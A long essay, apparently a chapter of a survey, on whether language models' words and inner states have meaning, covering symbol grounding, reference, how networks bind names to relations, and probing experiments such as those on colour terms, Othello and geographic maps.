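In the 2000s, other philosophers developed theories of phenomenal intentionality, on which original content comes from what experience is like. One of them, Brian Loar, had earlier identified beliefs by their causes and effects. He now imagined an isolated brain with exactly the same experiences as a normal person. The brain seems to have thoughts directed at objects, although it has never interacted with the objects it seems to perceive. On such a theory, Swampman has thoughts from the start. If consciousness also makes thinking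 of a horse different from thinking of a horsey look, it could help with the problem that Fodor could not solve.

On the strictest version of this view, if a language model is not conscious, none of its activations has original content, however well they track the world or guide its answers. They could have content only because conscious people interpret them. If the model is conscious, some of its states have content, but we would still have to find out which ones.

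These theories fall outside the naturalistic project. They also need a further account of reference, since duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth may have indistinguishable experiences while thinking of different liquids. Another difficulty is that people seem to keep their beliefs during dreamless sleep. Defenders can say that such beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would cause, but then causes and effects explain part of the content.

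### The dictionary and the zebra

Stevan Harnad restated Searle's problem without relying on consciousness or understanding. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything independently of the people who interpret them. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings, and she will never learn from the dictionary what any of them stands for. People who decipher ancient scripts do better because they already know another language and something about the world.

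Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad was more optimistic than Searle. Harnad criticised only systems that process symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could help solve the problem. His solution had three stages. First, the machine makes internal copies of the patterns that objects produce in its sensors. A neural network then learns which features of these patterns distinguish, for example, horses from other animals. Finally, the machine attaches names to the categories it has learned and combines the names. If it has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it sees.

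This gives the machine something the dictionary could not. But the machine attaches the name "horse" to another inner state, the output of a detector, and Harnad still has to explain what that state represents. If the detector also responds to cows at night, the disjunction problem arises again.

Adding a camera to a language model leaves the same question open. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with image inputs may represent only patterns of pixels, unless it has the right learning history. Connecting a model to a robot body does not by itself give it any new ability to refer, either. They think a text-only model could meet their requirements, which concern what training selects a model's states to do.

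### The octopus

Language models made Harnad's dictionary example more pressing, because they are pretrained only on text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

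The octopus does well as long as the conversation is about familiar things. It can even get away with a vague compliment when the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no idea what to say.

Current language models easily give advice about bears, but this does not settle the argument, because they were trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever write. Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to do. For example, someone may say "It's stuffy in here" to get another person to open a window. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn which intents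 go with which expressions, since the intents concern things outside language.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that statistical analysis can uncover properties that are not listed in the data. For example, researchers in 2013 trained a small network to predict missing words and found that the step from "man" to "woman" in its space of word vectors was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had labelled the words as masculine or feminine. This answers the claim that training on text can reveal nothing about meaning, but it does not show how the model would learn which people are queens.

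A model's words might refer even if Bender and Koller are right about learning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, distinguish whether a model can learn what words stand for from whether the words it produces stand for anything. For example, the answers Searle passes out of his room mean, in Chinese, that the man did not eat the hamburger, although Searle has learned nothing about hamburgers.

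### Meaning without reference

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller by appealing to conceptual role. People's writing reflects how they connect concepts, so a model trained on it can learn these connections without seeing anything. Piantadosi and Hill also deny that meaning always requires reference. "Justice" has no clear referent and "perpetual motion machine" has none, but both are meaningful.

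The second example supports less than it seems to. A person can understand "perpetual motion machine" by combining its three words, and at least "motion" and "machine" apply to things in the world. Someone who had only connected words with other words would be in the position of Harnad's dictionary reader. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Block's version of conceptual role ran from sensory inputs to behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether the statistical connections it learns are the inferences Block had in mind.

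Conceptual role also leaves reference open, as Twin Earth showed, so it cannot make a model's word "knife" refer to knives.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen try to explain reference without any inner link to the world. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. He has read one sentence about Giuseppe Peano, which was false because Kurt Gödel proved the result, and he knows nothing else of substance about Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

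Luke's beliefs cannot explain this, since they fit only Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Kripke and say that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model could be trained on the same sentence and then produce it. Its input would have a history that leads back to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. So they think the main question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have settled this, but they think a model looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

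Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention might be enough, like the one we attribute to a child who cannot explain what a name is. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Steffen Koch argues that developers design models to continue past patterns of use, and that this design can replace the intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

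Mandelkern and Linzen end with a story about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. Most people would say that his words refer to Peano. But Izzy seems to want to get out, so readers may be crediting him with intentions, and it is disputed whether language models have intentions of that kind.

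Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, attacks an earlier step in Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, their appeal to the different histories of "water" on Earth and Twin Earth. Ostertag argues that a term's history does not in general explain why it refers to what it does, so the quick argument from history to reference fails.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply from an internalist position. According to Søgaard, they agree that a historical account works for some kinds of words, but deny that it explains reference in general. That restriction is reasonable. "Peano" is one of the easiest cases for a historical account, because its users can defer to others. But when a speaker says "that is heavy", the history of "that" cannot determine which box she means.

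### Public words and inner states

Grindrod thinks that much of the debate has wrongly relied on theories of mental states, such as Fodor's and Dretske's. To decide whether a model's words are meaningful, he argues, we should apply theories of what makes words meaningful. The words could be meaningful even if the model had no inner states with content.

He takes one such theory from Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers can meet and recognise the person who bears the name, and they add to what the community knows about him. Consumers rely on this stock of information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can supply the information that goes with a name, and even early models could often classify "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation.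 Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this condition.

His second theory is Millikan's account of public language. People keep reproducing a word because using it has helped both speakers and hearers, and the lineage of those uses gives the word its function, whatever the speaker is thinking. Ants don't reproduce a word because it has been useful, so their pattern has no such function. A model produces words because of how people used them, though Grindrod admits that it does so in a very unhuman way. He leaves open how to treat "that" and ambiguous words like "bank", where the speaker's intention seems to decide what she means.

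Public meaning and inner content can therefore come apart:

| System | Do its words have public meaning? | Do its inner states have content? |
|---|---|---|
| a photocopier copying a biography of Shakespeare | yes | no |
| a rat choosing a route with its place cells | it has no words | yes, on Shea's theory |
| a language model | yes, if it inherits the meaning of its training text | this needs a separate argument |

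The photocopier example comes from Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They say that the words in a photocopy have derivative meaning because they come from words that somebody wrote. Even if a page blows into a faulty copier by accident, "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet in the copies.

Language models produce new sentences, so copying alone cannot explain how their output has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is an accident, like the pattern in the sand. A second program swaps one name for another in a real sentence and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the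 original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve something more general, the intelligibility of their training text, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard sorts the debate by two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations among expressions, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns their relation to the world. He finds five positions in the literature and proposes a sixth:

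| What a language model has | Who holds this, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| only syntax | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| inferential semantics | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| inferential semantics, and reference through the structure of its inner states | Søgaard in earlier papers |
| inferential semantics, and reference through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
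| inferential semantics, and reference only after people train it with feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| inferential semantics, and reference through both its inner structure and chains of communication | Søgaard |

He thinks the first two positions hardly differ, because a model is too small to memorise most of its training text and must draw inferences to predict the rest. People who call these inferences "syntax" may disagree only about what to call them.

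Søgaard's evidence for reference through inner structure is that researchers can match the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary and use the match to translate words. They can also match a language model's vectors with those of a model trained on images. He calls this weak reference because it relates the model's states to other representations rather than directly to the world. Harnad's solution left the same gap. Two maps may match because both are accurate, but the match doesn't explain what makes either one a map of India.

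Søgaard objects to relying on causal chains alone, because a model might learn from a large body of text only that full stops often come before capital letters. It would be causally connected to everyone who wrote the text, but nobody would say that it understood them. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but it does not count against Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether words refer. Søgaard's classification tends to hide the difference between referring and understanding, because he counts a system as having semantics if it produces meaningful words, has contentful inner states or understands language. He also assumes that producing and understanding language depend on the same capacities. The photocopier is a counterexample to that assumption if it counts as producing words at all.

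### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for the view that a model only inherits reference. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have inherited this reference from the training text. They also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, so that neither the names nor the things they stand for existed before.

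Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates whose intentions might still explain the reference. The first are the people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning, but a model without fine-tuning could probably produce a similar text. TheLLM's developers may have meant its words to refer, just as the maker of a thermometer means every reading to indicate a temperature. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's words referred. The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whomever the text describes, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising, though a reader could just as easily interpret a pattern in the sand.

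They suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On some theories of belief and intention, that would be evidence that it does.

The first example may have a simpler answer. The other words in the text are old and have inherited meanings, so "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever they describe, as Russell thought ordinary names do. But descriptions can be wrong, as in Kripke's example of Moses. Suppose the model had mixed up two revolutionaries, so that most of its facts were true of Danton. If it had still drawn those facts from whatever it stored about Robespierre, and would have given his name when asked who Marion Starlight was, there would be some reason to say that it had made mistakes about Robespierre. That reason would have to come from the model's inner states, because the history of the words in its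 text does not provide it.

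## Whether neural networks can join names to relations, 1988 to 2026

A language model that has stored facts about both Robespierre and Danton must have some way of linking each fact to the right man. Ramsey met a similar requirement by proposing that the arrangement of the names in a thinker's mind determines whether she judges that Andrew loves Beatrice or that Beatrice loves Andrew. In a written sentence, word order provides the arrangement. The state of a neural network is a list of numbers, and it isn't obvious how such a list could contain names, let alone arrange them.

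### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this difficulty to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They began with systematicity, the fact that people who can think that Andrew loves Beatrice can also think that Beatrice loves Andrew. Fodor's language of thought hypothesis explains this easily. It holds that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, so a thinker who can build one can build the other.

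Suppose a network has one unit that switches on for "Andrew loves Beatrice" and another for "Beatrice loves Andrew". The two units have no parts in common, so someone could train a network with the first but not the second. If minds were like this, it would be a coincidence that people can think both thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network's states had parts that recombine, the network would merely implement a system of symbols, much as transistors implement a program. They concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or add nothing to the symbolic theory that does explain it. The second outcome is a problem only for people who hoped that networks would replace symbols, since a network could represent that Andrew loves Beatrice perfectly well by implementing symbols.

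### Smolensky's products

Paul Smolensky showed in 1987, and in a longer article in 1990, how vectors in a neural network could have parts that can be recombined. If the vector (1, 2) stands for Andrew and (3, 1) for Beatrice, their sum is (4, 3) whether Andrew loves Beatrice or Beatrice loves Andrew, so simply adding the vectors loses the information about who loves whom.

Smolensky also gave a vector to each place in the relation. Let (1, 0) stand for the lover's place and (0, 1) for the beloved's. He called the things that fill the places fillers and the places roles. To put a filler in a role, multiply every number in the first vector by every number in the second. Andrew as lover gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and Beatrice as beloved gives one with the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids represents the whole arrangement:

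| | Andrew loves Beatrice | Beatrice loves Andrew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Sum of products, top row | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Sum of products, bottom row | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The grids differ, and a network can recover who fills each place. Multiplying the first grid by the vector for the lover role gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 for the top row and 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 for the bottom row, which is Andrew's vector. The grid does not yet encode that the relation is loving. To encode that, one can add a third filler for the verb, with its own role.

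With these roles, Andrew's numbers fill the left-hand column. Other roles mix his numbers with Beatrice's throughout the grid. If the lover's vector is (1, 1) and the beloved's is (1, −1), the grid for "Andrew loves Beatrice" has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). Multiplying this grid by the lover's vector and halving the result still gives Andrew's vector, (1, 2).

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's mixed grid is not a symbol with parts in their sense. When someone writes "Andrew loves Beatrice", the word "Andrew" is on the page and can have effects of its own, but Andrew's vector is not present in the grid. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, when he needed to explain why thinkers have to be.

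Researchers can now test the first objection by experiment. They can subtract "Andrew as lover" from a network's state and add "Carol as lover". If the network then behaves as if Carol loved Beatrice, the part they replaced affects its behavior, even though no single number stores that part.

A network could also keep the order more simply, by learning one vector for Andrew as lover and an unrelated one for Andrew as beloved, and then adding vectors as before. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, doubt that language models do this, because they would need a separate vector for every combination of a word and a position. A thousand names and two positions would take 2,000 vectors instead of 1,002. Such a network would also be unsystematic in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since having the vector for Andrew as lover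 would not give it the one for Andrew as beloved.

Behaviour alone has not shown which method networks use. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly when putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely on structures missing from their training. Later work traced part of the failure to quirks of the test. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it learned new ones as accurately as people did. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions. People are not perfectly systematic either, so the dispute is partly about what standard networks should meet.

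### Labels that tie a person to a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, examined the internal workings of language models. They gave LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, two sentences, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and one saying that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to link Bob to Thailand.

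They proposed that the model adds the same label to the activations for Alice and for France, and a different label to those for Bob and Thailand. Asked about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's label. (Strictly, each label is a pair of vectors, one for the person and one for the country.) To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to swap the labels while the model ran. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers according to the original sentences:

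| What they swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the direction of the change matters. The labels also carry over between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own labels, 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with labels from a task about biographies. Guessing would give about a third.

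Addition works here, though it lost the order of Andrew and Beatrice, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. One vector holds Alice plus the first label, and another holds France plus the first label. If the model added all four vectors into one, the total would be the same whichever country went with Alice.

The experiment also tests for less than Ramsey required. People live in countries and not the reverse, so the model only has to pair each person with the right country. Giving Andrew and Beatrice a shared label would show that they belong to one fact about loving, but not which of them loves the other.

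*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a common finding that models rely on order. If boxes A, B and C hold an apple, a banana and cherries, a model asked about box B looks for the second fruit because B is the second box. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this method works well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Across ten tasks, the nine models they tested combined it with two more precise methods, one that finds the answer through the word paired with it and one that uses a direct pointer to the answer.

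Tracking changes is harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find the overall state of the boxes consistently encoded in the activations at the final token. This result counts against the idea that the model keeps a complete, up-to-date list of what is where, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. A model could also work out the contents of one box when asked about it.

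### Reading off whole propositions

An ordinary probe might find Alice, Bob, France and Thailand in a model's activations, but it would find the same four if Alice and Bob swapped countries. Chalmers gives a more serious example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

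In 2024 Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt proposed propositional probes, which are meant to read whole propositions from a model's activations. To report that Alice lives in France, such a probe has to detect both names and that they go together. If a model binds things in several ways, depending on the task and where they occur in the text, a probe that detects only one of them will miss some propositions or pair the wrong things. Where order matters, the probe must also identify which thing fills which role.

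### Relations as additions

A network might represent a relation as an operation that turns one term into the other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. In one task, a model is given the example of Poland and Warsaw and has to complete "China" with "Beijing". They found that a key step was sometimes adding a vector that turns a country into its capital. Similar additions capitalized words or put them into the past tense.

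This vector is close to a name for "capital of", because adding it to the vectors for many different countries can give their capitals. But this method suits only some relations. Adding a vector to Andrew's gives a single point, so it cannot give everyone Andrew loves if he loves two people. The method fails completely for a symmetric relation like being near. If adding n to Aston's vector gives Barford's, and adding n to Barford's gives Aston's, then adding n twice changes nothing, so n is zero and the two towns have the same vector.

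Adding vectors may also work only in part of a model's activations. The activations for "boat" carry information about spelling and grammar as well as about boats. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that familiar sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen work only in the part that carries meaning.

### Facts that run one way

So far the facts have come from the prompt. Facts that a model learns in training are stored in its weights, the numerical settings that it keeps from one conversation to the next. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models can fail to recall these facts when the prompt reverses the order in which they were learned. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".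 When they then prompted a model with the description, it was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

A thinker who stored the fact as a single structure, with Barrington in one place and the film in another, should be able to recall it starting from either one. The result suggests that the models had instead learned to continue one phrase with another. The models can usually answer in both directions when the sentence is in the prompt, so the failure lies in how training stores the fact, not in an inability to handle the relation.

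Whether a model can reverse a relation it has learned also depends on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

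Researchers were still discussing the cause in 2025. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that transformers have trouble forming one consistent representation of a thing and keeping it separate from their representations of other things. None of these studies tested the models of 2026, so we can't tell from them how often the failure still occurs. But they show that a change in training removes much of it, so it isn't a limit on neural networks as such.

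### Variables and roles that networks learn

Much of the recent work is about whether networks learn something like symbols without anyone building them in. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama3-70B works out abstract rules. In the sequence "lamp chair lamp, cup pen cup, knife book", for example, the next word should be "knife" because the third word in each group repeats the first, whatever the words mean.

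Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head, the components that carry information from one token to another. Heads in the early layers turn words into variables based on how the words are related, so that "knife" becomes A and "book" becomes B. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern A, B with A. Later heads look up the word that A stands for and produce "knife". The middle step works on the variables regardless of which words they stand for, which is much of what people have meant by symbol processing.

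*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines where this ability comes from by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks trained on few words and few rules relied on simple statistics at first, and developed symbolic mechanisms only with much more training. The variety of the data mattered, but the design of the network did not. This bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's second complaint, because although nothing forces a network to be systematic, varied data can lead it to become so.

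McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks end up with sums of filler and role products. They chose the fillers and roles, then searched for vectors whose summed products, after a linear transformation, came as close as possible to the network's own states. They then replaced the network's states with these approximations and checked whether it still gave the right answer.

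The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the substitutes gave the right answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten runs. The method did badly when every letter had the same role. But giving every letter the same role worked well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the method does not find order in every network.

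McCoy and colleagues examined the activations of seven language models at the full stop after sentences like "The photographer called the teacher". They trained another network to reconstruct the sentence from those activations. It also reconstructed the sentence perfectly from substitutes for the activations, and never confused the photographer with the teacher. This meets Ramsey's demand that aRb differ from bRa. But it shows only that the activations contain the order, which the language model itself might not use.

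A further experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answers that worry. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's states for the input in every layer, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The model's accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points on every task. They then edited single parts. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in the role of describing the object and added it in the role of describing the subject. When asked to put the sentence in the present tense, the model answered as if the economists had been polite. Edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90 per cent of the time on average. A filler can therefore have effects of its own without having any numbers reserved for it, contrary to Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection.

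To rule out separate vectors for every combination, the researchers left some combinations out of the search. For example, the search might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the model's vectors for the two were unrelated, the researchers could not predict the missing one, and with three missing combinations a guess would be right one time in six. The predictions were right much more often than this in almost every case, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

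This evidence has limits. A short conventional program could perform the tasks, and the researchers had to supply the roles. The method describes the states without explaining how the network produces them. A network may also have well-structured states only for combinations in its training data. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

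### Symbols, or something close to them

McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbol systems without quite being them, rather than concluding that language models contain Fodor's symbols. Their best evidence is that the substitutes sometimes worked better than the model's own activations. For complex sentences, the reconstructing network was right 71 per cent of the time from GPT-OSS's own activations in a middle layer and 96 per cent from the substitutes. The reconstructing network had apparently learned to use a structure that GPT-OSS's states have only approximately.

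Taken together, the findings seem to show that language models bind names to relations well in some contexts and poorly in others. Their vectors have parts that recombine and affect what the model does, which is more than the first horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows. But binding can fail in the middle of a text when it works at the end, and a model that can name a film's director can fail to name the film when given the director. Classical symbols would not have these limits. Fodor could say that the models succeed to the extent that they implement symbols, but predicting where they fail would still require the details of the network.

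Nor does the success of networks show that thinkers can do without symbols. McCoy and colleagues point out that symbolic structure may emerge only because people, who already use symbols, produced the training data. They credit this point to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

None of these experiments shows what the parts refer to. Swapping two labels makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand, but the model would give the same answer whether its vector for "Thailand" represented a country or only a word and the words it tends to appear with. Williams notes that a model's states may match the world only because both match something else, such as the way people write about the world. If the match with the writing explains the model's success more directly than the match with the world does, the model may represent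 only the text.

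## What experiments have found inside language models, 2021 to 2026

Before asking whether a language model's states represent the world or only text, researchers need to know what evidence would show that they represent anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and worked out a test for each:

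| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about a property | train a probe to predict the property, and check it on new inputs |
| Use | the model uses that information in its task | remove the information and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | the activations can be wrong about the property | find an input where they seem to be wrong, correct them and see whether the output improves |

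Suppose researchers fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Perhaps it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researchers first train probes to tell nouns from verbs using BERT's activations. If nouns and verbs are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each word, so if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the difference. The researchers then degrade that information and check whether BERT's judgments get worse. Finally, they change the activations for "waltzes" until the probes classify it as a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, it had misrepresented the word.

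The successful probe shows only that BERT meets the first criterion, since the rest of BERT may never use the information the probe reads. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people have interpreted good probe results in several ways, and that it is not obvious what we can infer from them.

Removing information about only one property is hard because the same activations carry information about many things. BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us." If researchers remove the information about which nouns are plural and BERT loses this preference, the reason may be that they also scrambled its information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires the change to leave information about every other property intact, which real experiments can only approximate. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information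 about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, in an experiment close to Harding's example.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested only whether information was present. They located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They recorded the activations of three models trained on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) for the same words in sentences like "the red skirt is there".

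The researchers first tested whether colours that look more alike also have more similar activations, for example whether the activations for "red" are more like those for "orange" than those for "blue". In BERT's best layer for these sentences, the rank correlation was 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, the model and the colour space matched on about 62 per cent of such comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

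They also trained a linear regression to predict the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour samples from the models' activations for the words people use to name them. To check that the regression was not just memorising, they trained others on randomly swapped colours and subtracted the share of the variance these explained from the share the original explained. The difference was as high as 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

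Simpler methods came close to these results. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, scored 0.23 on the comparison of similarities and 0.72 on the regression. Statistics about which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17 and 0.71. On these figures, most of the colour structure found in BERT is already present in which words occur near colour words, though Abdou and colleagues thought that large models captured the colour space markedly better. They did not change the activations to test whether the models used this structure.

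### A board that a network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour, and every move must flip at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its training data included no description of the board.

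The network's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares at best. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent when trained on a network with random weights, so the probe could not have worked out the board by itself. But linear probes, which only weigh and add the activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent even in the trained network.

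Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. If it marks "mine" with +1 along some direction and "yours" with −1, a black disc has the value +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, so no single direction means "black". Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

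Both groups also changed the network's activations while it ran, so that the probe would read a board with one square altered. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed. These are the average numbers of errors per position in the later study:

| Change to the board | Activations left alone | Li and colleagues' method | Adding one vector at each layer |
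|---|---|---|---|
| one disc changes sides | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| one disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' method adjusts the activations in many small steps, and it worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Merely damaging the network would be unlikely to make its predictions right for a board that contradicts the moves in its input, so this result is good evidence that the network uses the information. It also answers the worry that some structural correspondence can always be found, because altering this one changes the output in the way we would expect if the network used it.

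It also comes close to meeting the third criterion, because the altered activations misrepresent the actual game and lead to moves that are illegal in it. But Harding's own test starts from a mistake that the network makes by itself. Such mistakes would be easier to find in a network trained on championship games, whose first choice of move was illegal 5 per cent of the time.

The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the whole board becomes readable. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, which suggests that the network combines the shortcut with the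 board representation.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes such results to support the idea that large language models can work as models of a world, learning its rules rather than memorising patterns. Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas ordinary text leaves out most details of the situations it describes.

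### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in models trained on ordinary text. They fed Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for smaller regions and for dates. The table gives R² for the largest model, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

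| What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|
| locations around the world | 0.91 |
| locations in the United States | 0.86 |
| locations in New York City | 0.36 |
| when historical figures died | 0.84 |
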